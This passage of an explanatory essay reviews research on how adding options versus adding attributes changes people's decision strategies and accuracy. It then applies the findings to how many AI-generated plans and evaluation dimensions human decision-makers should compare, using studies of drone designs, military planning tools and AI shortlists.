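With four apartments, she can keep trading off four attributes, however many attributes the site lists. If there are sixteen apartments, she can consider only one attribute, so she can't make trade-offs and her rule becomes noncompensatory. To avoid this, she must either work harder or spend her effort unevenly, using elimination or screening to read a little about most apartments and a lot about a few.

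Effort can therefore explain the asymmetry if people limit their total effort and prefer to keep making trade-offs when they can. This is a hypothesis, but Kerstholt's results fit it. Men opened fewer facts about each apartment when she doubled the number of apartments, and more when she doubled the number of attributes. The hypothesis also fits Stanley and Wedell's finding that people used the lexicographic rule more often with larger sets of groceries.

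People do not put a fixed amount of effort into a decision, though. The men in Kerstholt's study opened more cells in total when the tables were larger, and people looking at five holiday packages made almost twice as many fixations as people looking at two. The explanation requires only that effort grows more slowly than the number of alternatives, so that each alternative gets less effort. It would be wrong if people with many alternatives eliminated some of them even when they had plenty of time and energy to weigh everything.

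### Rejection as part of the task

A person choosing one apartment from eight has to reject seven, but she does not have to drop any attributes. Rejecting an apartment therefore brings her closer to a choice, while dropping an attribute only makes the remaining steps easier. This could encourage people to eliminate apartments even if doing so saved no effort.

Payne's review describes work in which Clyde Coombs and colleagues asked people either to pick one of three gambles or to reject one. The preference orders were similar, but more consistent when people rejected. Rejecting one gamble leaves two to compare, as a screen does, and people seem to manage that step reliably.

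Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein suggested that part of choosing is finding a short, coherent set of reasons for the choice. Cutoffs supply such reasons, because "it was over my limit" is enough to explain rejecting an apartment. The number of rejections to explain grows with the number of apartments but not with the number of attributes, although more attributes offer more possible reasons for each rejection.

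If rejection is the cause, elimination should largely disappear when people rate every alternative, because a rating task involves no rejections. Extra alternatives should then make people read less about each one, but the amount they read should not vary much more from one alternative to another. Comparing rating and choosing with the same sets of apartments could distinguish this explanation from a limit on effort, because people with such a limit should simplify in both tasks.

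### Keeping track of totals

Counts of operations leave out the effort of keeping track of one's progress through a decision. In the 1986 analysis, Bettman and colleagues found that the rule and the size of the table together predicted errors better than the operation counts did. They suggested that larger problems might involve more "bookkeeping", such as remembering the current best alternative or which ones have been eliminated.

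With weighted adding, how much a person must remember depends on the order of reading. A person who reads by alternative needs to remember only one running total and the best total so far, regardless of the number of alternatives or attributes. Johnson and Payne similarly note that their simulated expected value rule makes little demand on working memory because it combines partial results as soon as possible.

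A person who reads by attribute, however, has a partial total for every apartment after reading the rents, and she must update each one when she reads the commutes. With eight apartments she has to remember eight totals, regardless of the number of attributes. If she uses elimination by aspects, she can still read by attribute but has to remember only which apartments are left. Memory could therefore explain why extra alternatives matter more than extra attributes, but only for people who read by attribute.

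Elimination also relies on memory, because participants in Bettman and colleagues' experiment had to remember which candidates and attributes they had already eliminated. Elimination by aspects accounted for 32 percent of the trials with errors and weighted adding for 27 percent, although each was only one of six rules. Showing people running totals, or greying out rejected apartments, would test how much memory matters. If people eliminated less when they could see their totals, the burden of remembering those totals would be part of the reason they eliminate.

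### How much of the difference is in the names

The claim that people change strategy when the number of alternatives grows, but not when the number of attributes grows, depends partly on how researchers classify behaviour. In both cases, a person leaves some of the table unread. Researchers call this selective attention when she skips attributes (columns) and a noncompensatory strategy when she stops reading alternatives (rows).

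The usual strategy names conflate what a person drops with whether she drops it because of the values she has read. These two distinctions give four combinations.

| What she drops | Without reading its values | Because of its values |
|---|---|---|
| An attribute | She never reads the energy ratings | She finds that every apartment has the same rating and ignores it |
| An alternative | She never opens the second page of listings | She reads that the rent is over her limit and rejects the apartment |

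The standard comparison sets the top left cell against the bottom right one, but the other two cells also describe real behaviour. Some participants in the product experiments by Grebitus and Roosen ignored whole alternatives, and students choosing among 32 gambles never tried some of them. Ignoring an alternative without looking at it is a form of selective attention, even though the person drops a row. For the other cell, Payne describes an idea from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, that people cancel out whatever two gambles have in common. People who do this drop information because of its content, but they do not necessarily give up trade-offs.

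Part of the asymmetry would probably disappear if researchers classified both responses the same way. Extra alternatives and extra attributes both lead people to leave some information unread. Someone who screens eight apartments down to four and then weighs everything about those four still uses weighted adding for the final choice, as does someone who ignores four attributes. Researchers who say that only the first person changed strategy are counting the screening as part of her decision rule.

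There is still a good reason to count it, because screening and ignoring an attribute are different processes. If someone shuffled the scores in the table, a person who ignores the energy ratings because she cares little about them would still ignore them, but a person who screens would reject different apartments. Screening also rules out trade-offs that a person who only ignores an attribute still makes.

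Payne's evidence falls mainly in the bottom right cell, because his participants read a little about some apartments and said why they were rejecting them. So the names did not cause the difference he found, though they can exaggerate it in studies that rely on the share of cells opened.

A theory that treats every rule as a pattern of attention, such as Wichary and Smolen's, removes the distinction. Johnson and Meyer's results are compatible with that theory. Researchers who accept such a theory would still have to explain why extra alternatives make the weights more unequal than extra attributes do.

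### Three accounts of how people change their method

In 1982, Payne compared three general accounts of why people choose differently in different tasks. The accounts have different implications for the contrast between alternatives and attributes, though none was designed to explain it.

On the *cost-benefit* account, people select a strategy by weighing its effort against benefits such as the chance of a correct decision. Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell developed the fullest version in 1978. Payne thought the effect of the number of alternatives fitted this account very well, and some people describe making such a trade-off. One participant in his apartment experiment noted how many apartments there were, decided not to work through all the characteristics, and added, "Start eliminating them as soon as possible."

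The effort that elimination saves cannot explain the asymmetry, since the counts show slightly larger savings when attributes are added than when alternatives are. The explanation may instead lie in the benefits of making trade-offs. People who value trade-offs can keep making them with little loss by ignoring minor attributes, but they cannot do this indefinitely as alternatives are added. The participant's remark is consistent with this, because it gave the large number of apartments as the reason for not reading every attribute.

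In the *perceptual* account, from Tversky and Kahneman, people first edit a problem into a simpler form, usually without noticing, and then evaluate what remains in the same way every time. Payne found it unclear how this account would handle the number of alternatives. It fits the response to extra attributes better, although Payne does not say so. Someone who leaves out minor attributes and weighs the rest has edited the problem but kept the same decision rule. Screening out alternatives could also count as editing, but then the account does not explain why people remove alternatives in one case and attributes in the other. The account also suggests that people should respond similarly, but many people in the experiment with gambles did not change strategy.

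On the third account, people follow learned rules that pair a condition with an action, which psychologists call a *production system*. A condition triggers its action automatically, so people don't have to compare strategies before each choice. Payne suggests that people might learn from experience that elimination gives a satisfactory result with little effort when there are many alternatives. After that, a large number of alternatives would be enough to trigger elimination. People might then eliminate even when the set is small enough for them to weigh everything.

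Johnson and Payne raise a problem with the cost-benefit account. If people have to decide how to decide, they may also have to decide how to make that decision, and so on without end. Johnson and Payne think it more likely that people learn over time when screening is worthwhile. The results of a choice are often a poor guide, because people rarely find out what the rejected alternatives would have been like. But people can notice shortcuts while they are choosing. Someone comparing apartments, for example, may notice that checking the rent first would have spared them most of the reading.

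A learned rule can describe the asymmetry, but perhaps too easily, since a psychologist could just as well write a rule that starts elimination when there are many attributes. Explaining why people learn one rule and not the other depends on the structure of the task. Screening is worthwhile when there are many alternatives, but when there are many attributes it is enough to ignore the minor ones. The number of alternatives may also be an easier cue to learn, because people usually see how many apartments a site has found before they see how many facts it gives about each.

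A rule based only on the number of alternatives would also be too simple, because the bankers in *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior* responded to similarity as well. Payne expected a full explanation to combine all three accounts.

An experiment could still show how much people rely on learned rules. Researchers could give people large sets in which the best alternative usually fails the most obvious cutoff, and tell them after each choice what they had missed. People who weigh the pros and cons of a strategy each time should soon stop using that cutoff, while those who follow a learned rule should keep eliminating alternatives for some time and might do so again in the next large set.

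## What each does to the quality of the choice

A change of strategy affects the quality of a choice only if it changes what the person chooses. Someone who screens eight apartments may still pick the one she would have chosen after weighing everything, and someone who skips half of a long list of attributes may choose almost as well. Psychologists have estimated how much quality is lost by programming decision rules into a computer and checking which alternatives the rules select. Economists have used surveys to estimate how random people's answers become as choice tables grow.

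### Simple rules in small and large problems

In their simulation of gambles, Johnson and Payne recorded the quality of each rule's choices and the effort they took. They ran six rules on 200 random problems in each of 36 conditions. They varied the number of gambles, the number of outcomes, and whether the probabilities of the outcomes were fairly similar or more unequal. Half of the conditions allowed *dominated* gambles. An alternative is dominated if another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. For gambles, Johnson and Payne used a version of this test that takes probabilities into account.

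They judged each choice by its expected value. One rule calculated expected value in full, so it was always right, and another chose at random. The other four took shortcuts:

- The *equiprobable* rule adds up a gamble's payoffs and ignores their probabilities, like weighted adding with equal weights.
- The *most-likely* rule compares only the most probable payoff of each gamble, so it resembles the lexicographic rule.
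- *Maximin* picks the gamble whose worst payoff is highest.
- *Elimination by aspects* takes the outcomes one at a time and drops every gamble that pays less than the mean payoff. If several gambles survive to the end, it picks one at random. This version ignores probabilities, so it does not start with the most important attribute, as the person in the apartment example does.

With dominated gambles allowed and fairly similar probabilities, elimination by aspects found the best of two gambles 63 percent of the time and the best of eight 36 percent. It found the best gamble 58 percent of the time when there were two outcomes and 43 percent when there were eight. Extra gambles therefore seem to do more harm than extra outcomes. But guessing also gets harder with more gambles. Random choice finds the best of two gambles half the time and the best of eight only 13 percent of the time, while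 the number of outcomes makes no difference to it. Johnson and Payne therefore also used a measure that corrects for chance:

relative performance = (expected value of the chosen gamble − average expected value) / (highest expected value − average expected value)

The score is 1 for the best gamble and 0 for one that is only as good as the average. These are the scores for the same conditions:

| Rule | 2 gambles | 4 gambles | 8 gambles | 2 outcomes | 4 outcomes | 8 outcomes |
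|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equiprobable | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Most-likely | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Maximin | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

By this measure, adding gambles hardly hurt any of the four rules and helped maximin and elimination by aspects, while adding outcomes hurt all four. The pattern was similar when the probabilities were more unequal, except that the most-likely rule then lost little from adding either gambles or outcomes.

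If a rule ranks alternatives by a score that has a correlation of *r* with their true values, and both scores and values are roughly bell-shaped, the rule captures a share *r* of the possible gain over random choice, whether it chooses from two alternatives or eight. Extra attributes lower *r* unless the rule uses them. The most-likely rule uses one payoff per gamble, which is half of the payoffs with two outcomes and an eighth with eight. Elimination by aspects improves with more gambles partly because it needs more cutoffs to eliminate all but one, so it uses more payoffs.

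Part of the measured loss from extra attributes does not leave the chooser worse off. Suppose a site lists four attributes for each apartment and a renter weighs them all, so her score is 1. If the site adds four equally important attributes and she ignores them, she chooses the same apartment, but her expected score falls to 0.71, the correlation between totals on four attributes and totals on all eight. She only misses a chance to choose better, but the longer list does make her worse off if it distracts her from attributes that matter more or if she makes more mistakes in adding them up.

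Extra alternatives can worsen a decision maker's choice if they lead her to use fewer attributes. With the usual weights, her expected score falls from 1 with four attributes to 0.91 with two and 0.73 with one. The simulation could not show this loss because each rule stayed the same regardless of the number of gambles.

### When no option is dominated

Elimination by aspects scored much lower when Johnson and Payne removed the dominated gambles. With fairly similar probabilities, its average score fell from 0.49 to 0.10. Without them, the average was 0.16 with two gambles, 0.10 with four and 0.03 with eight. By number of outcomes, it was 0.10 with two, 0.18 with four and 0.01 with eight. With eight gambles, the rule found the best one 12 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would.

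The eight-apartment table from earlier shows how this happens. None of its apartments is dominated. The average total is 62.5, and the best apartment, A, has 69. Elimination by aspects leads to G, with 63, for a relative performance of 0.5 / 6.5, or 0.08. Adding four poor apartments that score 4 on every attribute, for totals of 40, doesn't change the choice, because all four fail the rent cutoff. But it lowers the average total to 55, which raises the relative performance of the same choice to 8 / 14, or 0.57. In this table, elimination screens out poor apartments but does little to help the person choose among good ones.

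When no alternative is dominated, one that is better than another on some attribute must be worse on a different one. For example, if there are only two outcomes, the gamble with the higher first payoff has the lower second payoff. A gamble that passes the first cutoff therefore tends to have lower payoffs on the remaining outcomes.

A rule that makes trade-offs can still choose poorly if its weights are wrong. When probabilities were more unequal and no gambles were dominated, the equiprobable rule, which is compensatory, fell to about 0.21. The most-likely rule still averaged 0.82; it is not compensatory, but it uses the payoff that matters most.

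The numbers of alternatives and attributes affect how many alternatives are dominated. In a table of random, unrelated values with eight alternatives, an average of 5.3 are dominated with two attributes, 2.2 with four and 0.2 with eight, because each extra attribute gives an alternative another chance to beat the others at something. Adding alternatives raises the dominated share. With four attributes, it is 6 percent for two alternatives and 27 percent for eight. This probably helps explain why elimination did better with more gambles and worse with more outcomes.

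Johnson and Payne consider it unclear how common dominated options are in practice. If someone has already removed the poor options, as an estate agent might for apartments or a designer for AI-generated plans, elimination is of little further use.

### Elimination in order of importance

In later simulations, Payne and colleagues gave elimination by aspects a fairer test. They compared ten rules on tables with two, five or eight alternatives and two, five or eight attributes. The weights were the same for every alternative, as they are in a choice between apartments, and elimination started with the most important attribute. Its relative performance averaged 0.65, compared with about 0.3 in the earlier simulations, and it took roughly half as many operations as weighted adding. Payne and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the order of the attributes. They also reported results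 for the better of two cutoffs, and a person might not know which cutoff to pick.

A combined rule did well in all conditions without a time limit. It used elimination until three or fewer alternatives remained and then switched to weighted adding, much as people in the apartment experiment did. In the eight-apartment example, it selects apartment E, which has a relative performance of 0.54.

The accuracy scores are averages over all sizes of table, so they do not show whether adding alternatives or adding attributes lowers accuracy more. But Payne and colleagues also limited how many operations a rule could use. Weighted adding needed 160 operations on average, so with a limit of 50 it often had to stop before it had looked at every alternative, and its accuracy dropped sharply. Elimination by aspects fell only to an average of 0.56 and was the most accurate rule in three of the four types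 of problem. If people will not work much harder when alternatives are added, elimination may be the best rule they can complete, even though weighted adding would give a better result if they finished it.

### How surveys measure error

Computer programs carry out a rule without slips, but people do not. In discrete choice surveys, economists allow for this by assuming that an alternative's value to a person is a weighted sum of its attributes, *V*, plus a random error. The chance of choosing alternative *i* is then

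P(i) = exp(λVᵢ) / [exp(λV₁) + exp(λV₂) + … + exp(λVₙ)]

where λ, the *scale*, is high when choices are consistent. The variance of the error is proportional to 1/λ². If one of two apartments is worth one unit more than the other, people choose it 73 percent of the time when λ is 1. When λ is 0.5, and the error variance is therefore four times as large, they choose it 62 percent of the time.

The error includes anything the weighted sum does not predict, such as slips, guesses, or a decision rule the model cannot represent. The share of bad choices can change even when the error variance stays the same. If λ stays at 1 and the best apartment is worth one unit more than each of the others, people choose it 73 percent of the time from two apartments but only 28 percent from eight.

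Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, studied how error changes with the complexity of a choice. They measured complexity by entropy, which is high when many alternatives are about equally likely to be chosen:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

A choice between two equally attractive apartments has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice among eight has an entropy of 2.08. If a new attribute makes one of the two apartments so attractive that 90 percent of people would choose it, entropy falls to 0.33. So by this definition an extra attribute can make a choice simpler.

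Swait and Adamowicz applied a measure of complexity to ten data sets, four of real choices and six from surveys, on topics from yogurt and orange juice to commuting and camping. Complexity affected error in eight of them. In four of these, error was highest at medium complexity, and in the other four it fell steadily as complexity rose. Swait and Adamowicz suggest that people may try harder when a choice is complex, or that error falls because the alternatives become nearly equal in value. Every choice within a survey had the same number of alternatives, so the surveys cannot show whether extra alternatives or extra attributes raise error more.

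In *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, Swait and Adamowicz (1997) also looked for changes of strategy, using 3,942 choices of frozen orange juice by 280 people. Their model allowed people to move between groups with different attribute weights from one choice to the next, and three groups fitted best. As complexity rose beyond a fairly low level, people became less likely to be in the group that used the most information and more likely to be in one that relied mainly on brand and sweetness. The same shift occurred as people worked through their 16 choices, which suggests fatigue.

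This is evidence that people simplify, but it does little to show whether more alternatives or more attributes make them do so. Each juice had the same four attributes besides its brand, and the number of alternatives changed only in that some choices let people buy nothing. The groups differ in their weights, but that difference could reflect selective attention as easily as new decision rules. In the published version, *The Influence of Task Complexity on Consumer Choice*, Swait and Adamowicz (2001) describe their approach as working within a compensatory framework.

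### An experiment with yogurt

*Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice* (Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest, 2001) reports the survey that comes closest to separating the number of alternatives from the number of attributes. In it, 909 Dutch yogurt buyers each made eight choices between two yogurts with seven attributes, always with the option of buying neither. Each person then made eight more choices in one of six groups. One group saw only three attributes, and others saw more yogurts.

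Conlon and colleagues compared accuracy across 56 choice sets. They measured it by the value of what people chose, as in Johnson and Payne's simulation, and by the probability that people chose the best option, correcting both measures for chance. The size of the table had no significant effect on either measure. People were more accurate when the options differed more in overall value and when the options were strong and weak on the same attributes. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people work harder when the table is bigger but do not make enough extra effort when the trade-offs are difficult.

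However, they measured the table's size by a single count of mental steps, which treats yogurts and attributes alike. If extra attributes lowered accuracy and extra yogurts raised it, the effects could cancel out. Their separate estimates of λ for each choice set are some evidence of this. The table below averages them for four of the groups and shows the error variance these averages imply.

| Yogurts | Attributes | Average λ | Error variance, compared with the first row |
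|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.53 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.58 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 7 | 1.45 | 0.55 |

With two yogurts, the error variance was twice as high with seven attributes as with three. Adding yogurts did not raise it and may have halved it, but Conlon and colleagues warn that error variances are not comparable between sets with different numbers of alternatives. The table is therefore better evidence that extra attributes worsen choices than that extra yogurts improve them.

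Even the higher "error" with seven attributes than with three could mean that people spread their attention more thinly, without making more mistakes. In the formula, doubling λ has the same effect as doubling every weight, so if people cared more about price, fruit and fat content when they saw nothing else, the model would record their choices as less random. Davis, Burton and Kragt show in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* that researchers can draw wrong conclusions when they overlook this overlap between weights and scale.

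The finding that set size does not reduce accuracy may also not extend to larger or less familiar sets. The medical trainees' success at finding the cheapest drug plan fell from about 0.5 with three plans to 0.25 with nine, after correcting for chance as Conlon and colleagues do for the probability of choosing the best option. However, this measure judges the trainees on cost alone.

### Other surveys disagree about size

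Transport researchers have varied the size of the table more systematically. In *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005) varied five features of a survey about travel times and costs in Chile, including the numbers of alternatives and attributes. All five affected how consistently people chose. But they had no systematic effect on willingness to pay, the amount of money people would give up for an improvement in another attribute, such as a shorter trip. Willingness to pay is a ratio of two weights, so λ cancels out. If people had responded to larger tables by concentrating on cost, for example, the ratio should have changed. The survey's design seems to have affected how random people's choices were, while their average trade-offs stayed about the same.

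Chintakayala, Hess and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates*, ran a similar test in the United Kingdom and found less cause for concern. Some of the more complex designs produced less error, and the researchers concluded that people could cope with many alternatives and attributes. They also note that a survey with few attributes may leave out something people need to know. People then have to guess at the missing facts, which may make their answers look random.

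Some of the disagreement may come from how studies define complexity. DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, used five measures of each choice set's structure, whereas Swait and Adamowicz used one. A single score can hide effects that run in opposite directions. Dellaert, Donkers and van Soest, in *Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models*, treated the number of alternatives, the number of attributes and the similarity of the best options as separate parts of complexity. They found that complexity and the time people took affected not only the error but also people's decision strategies and the values they placed on attributes. Researchers who use a model that allows only the error to change may therefore mistake a new strategy for carelessness.

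### Consistent choices and good choices

Extra alternatives change people's strategy more reliably than extra attributes do. But the yogurt survey and the diamond experiments suggest that extra attributes add more error. In the diamond experiments, people failed to carry out a compensatory rule more often with eight attributes than with four. These findings are compatible because error variance measures how predictable people's choices are, and predictable choices can still be wrong.

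Suppose someone faces the eight apartments several times and always uses the lexicographic rule. She chooses C every time, with 64 points, and a model that gives rent a very large weight predicts her choices perfectly. Someone else weighs all four attributes but makes slips, so she chooses A, E and C equally often. Her choices look much more random, but they average 66 points. Moving from weighted adding to a simple rule can therefore make a person's choices more consistent but worse. Keeping weighted adding as the list of attributes grows can make them less consistent but better, because the person has more steps in which to slip but still makes the trade-offs.

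This holds less well when researchers pool many people's choices. If one person eliminates on rent and another on commute, each is consistent, but a model with one set of weights treats the difference between them as error. The same can happen when different people ignore different attributes, which Grebitus and Roosen observed more often with four products than with two. So a change of strategy can raise or lower the measured error, depending on how much people differ and whether the model allows for those differences.

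Researchers could separate consistency from quality by showing people the same table twice and comparing their choices with their own ratings of the attributes. Slips would show up as different answers to the same table, but if someone made the same poor choice both times, the decision rule would be the likely cause. Researchers could then vary the number of alternatives and the number of attributes separately to see which kind of error each one causes.

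The main benefit of extra alternatives is that a larger set may contain something better, but none of the chance-corrected scores measure this. Weng, Morrison and colleagues offered people one, two or three alternatives to the status quo in *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions*. They found signs that extra options helped people find one that matched their preferences, but also that the added complexity made this harder. Their estimates of how much people valued the options did not differ between the three versions.

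A rough calculation shows how large the benefit can be. If the values of apartments are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of two averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight averages 1.42. Someone choosing from eight therefore does better than a perfect chooser with two if she captures at least 40 percent of the possible gain. Elimination by aspects captured 58 percent with eight gambles when dominated ones were allowed, which would be enough, but only 3 percent when they were not.

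## Adding AI-generated plans or adding evaluation dimensions

When an AI system writes the options, its designer can choose how many plans people compare and on how many dimensions. Someone renting an apartment, by contrast, has little control over how many are on the market. The system can easily write ten more plans or score every plan on one more dimension. A designer who wants people to choose well has to decide whether to add plans, dimensions, or neither.

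### Plans as alternatives, scores as attributes

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler proposes dividing up large tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug, instead of handing each one to a single opaque AI agent that both plans and acts. Generative models propose diverse plans, diverse critics help to compare and select them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps under supervision. Users discard most of the plans. Drexler considers this division safer because the planners must write down their plans where people can inspect them, and he considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection.

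Each plan is an alternative, and each dimension on which the critics score it is an attribute. An official choosing among plans scored on cost, risk, speed and reversibility has the same kind of table as someone comparing apartments on rent, commute, size and quiet. Drexler does not say how many plans or scores the table should contain.

The U.S. Air Force has tested AI planners in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second experiment, staff took about 16 minutes to write three courses of action, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Not all of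 the AI plans would have worked, and a general told Breaking Defense (2025) that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third experiment, 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the plans that people wrote in about 19 minutes. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

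These figures measure how fast and how well people and machines write plans, but not whether a commander chooses better from ten plans than from three. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, a 2025 paper on planning ground combat by simulation, lists how best to group the results for the decision-maker as an open question.

### Experiments with more options

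The newest relevant experiment varied how different the options were, not how many there were. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people sets of eight posters and asked which they liked most. They made the posters by hand but arranged them in a grid, as image generators do. Some sets ranged from very sparse to very busy designs, and others stayed near the middle of that range. People chose one of the two middle designs 56 percent of the time from the varied sets and 34 percent of the time from the similar ones. Random choice would give 25 percent.

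Chen and Jiao conclude that more varied output may not lead to more varied choices. The difference between the two kinds of set is hard to interpret, because the similar sets had four designs in the middle of the range and the measure counted only two. The 56 percent is still well above chance. If people choose plans in the same way, a designer who adds an extreme plan could change which of the other plans they choose, because a different plan would then be in the middle.

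In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) asked 156 students, 29 of them drone hobbyists, to choose the best design from sets of 2, 8 and 16 AI-generated drones. The students saw 3D renderings, a table and chart of simulated performance, or both. Xu and colleagues defined the best design as the one closest to an ideal on four equally weighted objectives: hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost. The last two columns below show the results corrected for guessing, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

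| Designs shown | Best design chosen, data only | Best design chosen, data and renderings | Data only, corrected | Data and renderings, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.9% | 63.8% | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 47.5% | 30.0% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 41.3% | 24.4% | 0.37 | 0.19 |

With data only, accuracy fell steeply as the number of designs rose from two to eight, then hardly changed. But each set size had a different design problem, and the problem with two designs was unusually easy. One drone was worse than the other on all four objectives, so almost any rule would have rejected it.

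The 16-design problem involved a trade-off. The best design had the longest hover time and the most lift, but it was also the fifth most expensive, so anyone who screened on cost could easily have rejected it. The second most popular design cost $646, compared with $1,584 for the best design. Students who chose it may have given cost more weight than the scoring did. The scoring also in effect counted lift twice, because effective lift is maximum lift minus the drone's own weight.

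Other experiments tested what happens when software shortens the list of options. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a wildfire by putting out one burning tile at a time. An AI agent scored every burning tile, and players could choose only tiles whose scores were within a set margin of the best. Reducing the margin from wide to zero cut the choice from every burning tile to little more than the best-scoring one.

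The best margin was about a tenth of the range of scores. With it, players earned 29.65 percent more reward than players with a free choice and 2.31 percent more than the agent alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from the agent's ranking, but players added a little by choosing among its top candidates.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested shortlists for questions with one right answer. Their 450 participants named objects in photographs, labelled the emotion in online comments, or said what type of thing a name referred to. Some got no help, and some always got three answers suggested by a model. Others got a list that was longer when the model was less certain, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers depending on the task. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often. People were more accurate with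 the varying lists in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations.

In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the average list from 2.49 to 2.77 answers. Accuracy was 56.9 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for the shorter lists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At any given list length, people were about equally accurate in both versions. The version with longer lists did worse because it produced fewer single-answer lists, on which people were most accurate.

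In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) tested the effect of length more directly by giving people lists of different lengths for the same images. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people about 1,200 images. When the list included the right answer, people were more accurate with shorter lists, unless the images were easy. Guessing alone would produce some of this difference.

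These experiments can show the harm of a longer list but not the benefit, because once the right answer is on the list, any further answer can only mislead, whereas a further plan may be better than all the others. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the lists do not indicate which of their answers are more credible, which is another difference from scored plans.

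In a test reported in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (2021), email writers preferred a median of three suggested phrases at first, and four after trying other numbers. They took about four seconds to select a phrase. Plans take much longer to read, so people may want even fewer of them, although they may also accept more effort when more is at stake.

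### Experiments with more dimensions

There is less evidence about adding dimensions. The closest is from the drone experiment, where renderings added information about designs whose scores people could already see. Choosing between two drones from data alone, people picked the better one 155 times. When the renderings were added, 55 of those choices switched to the other drone, which looked more conventional. With 8 and 16 designs, accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points.

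One student wrote of a design with the best statistics, "I don't think it would actually work in real life". Such doubts may have been right, since the simulator may have missed features such as ease of maintenance, and students had instructions to use their engineering judgment. Still, many students let an unscored impression override the four objectives.

Older research varied the number of facts behind a single AI prediction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested models that used either two or eight features, with their workings either visible to people or hidden. It measured how well people could predict a model's output, how far they departed from it and whether they noticed its errors. These measures are useful for studying a critic that scores plans, but they do not concern choosing among plans.

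Research on shopping suggests that extra dimensions can help or harm decisions. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) cites evidence that more attributes can improve decisions by giving people more diagnostic information, which helps them tell good options from bad. It also cites earlier work in which decisions first improved and then got worse as the total amount of information grew.

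None of these experiments varies the number of AI-generated plans and the number of evaluation dimensions independently. The drone experiment comes closest, but it used different problems for different set sizes, and its renderings are not equivalent to scores. A direct test could show people 3 or 12 plans with 4 or 12 dimensions and use a simulator to value the plan they choose. If researchers drew the short lists at random from the long ones, differences between problems could not explain the results.

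### How many plans are worth having

Without such a test, a simple model can show what the answer depends on. The model is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose again that values are independent and follow a bell curve, so that the best of *n* plans lies on average E(*n*) standard deviations above the mean. If a person's impressions of the plans also follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r* with the true values, then

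expected gain over a random pick = *r* × E(*n*)

More plans raise E(*n*), but they may lower *r* if she screens them crudely or reads each one less carefully. The next table shows how much of her former *r* she must keep for a longer list to be worthwhile.

| Plans | E(*n*) | Share of *r* she must keep to match 3 plans | Share of *r* she must keep to match half as many plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | | |
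| 6 | 1.27 | 67% | 67% |
| 12 | 1.63 | 52% | 78% |
| 24 | 1.95 | 43% | 84% |

Twelve plans are better than three unless *r* falls below about 52 percent of its value with three plans. For example, someone with an *r* of 0.9 gains 0.76 standard deviations from three plans. With twelve plans she gains 0.98 if her *r* falls to 0.6, but only 0.65 if it falls to 0.4. With each further doubling of the number of plans, a smaller drop in *r* is enough to cancel the benefit. Going from 12 plans to 24 makes her worse off if her *r* drops by more than 16 percent.

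Whether *r* is likely to fall by half depends on how many dimensions she stops using. If *m* dimensions are equally important and unrelated, and she uses *k* of them, then *r* = √(*k*/*m*). If she used every dimension for three plans, she can drop almost three-quarters of them for twelve plans and still gain more. With twelve dimensions, using four to compare twelve plans gives an *r* of 0.58 and a gain of 0.94, compared with 0.85 for three plans judged on all twelve. Using only three dimensions reduces the gain to 0.81.

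This makes a long list look attractive even to someone who handles it crudely. But the calculation assumes that a good score on one dimension reveals nothing about the others, and plans often involve trade-offs, with the cheap ones riskier and the fast ones harder to reverse. If every pair of dimensions has a correlation of *c*, the formula becomes

*r* = √( *k*[1 + (*m* − 1)*c*] / *m*[1 + (*k* − 1)*c*] )

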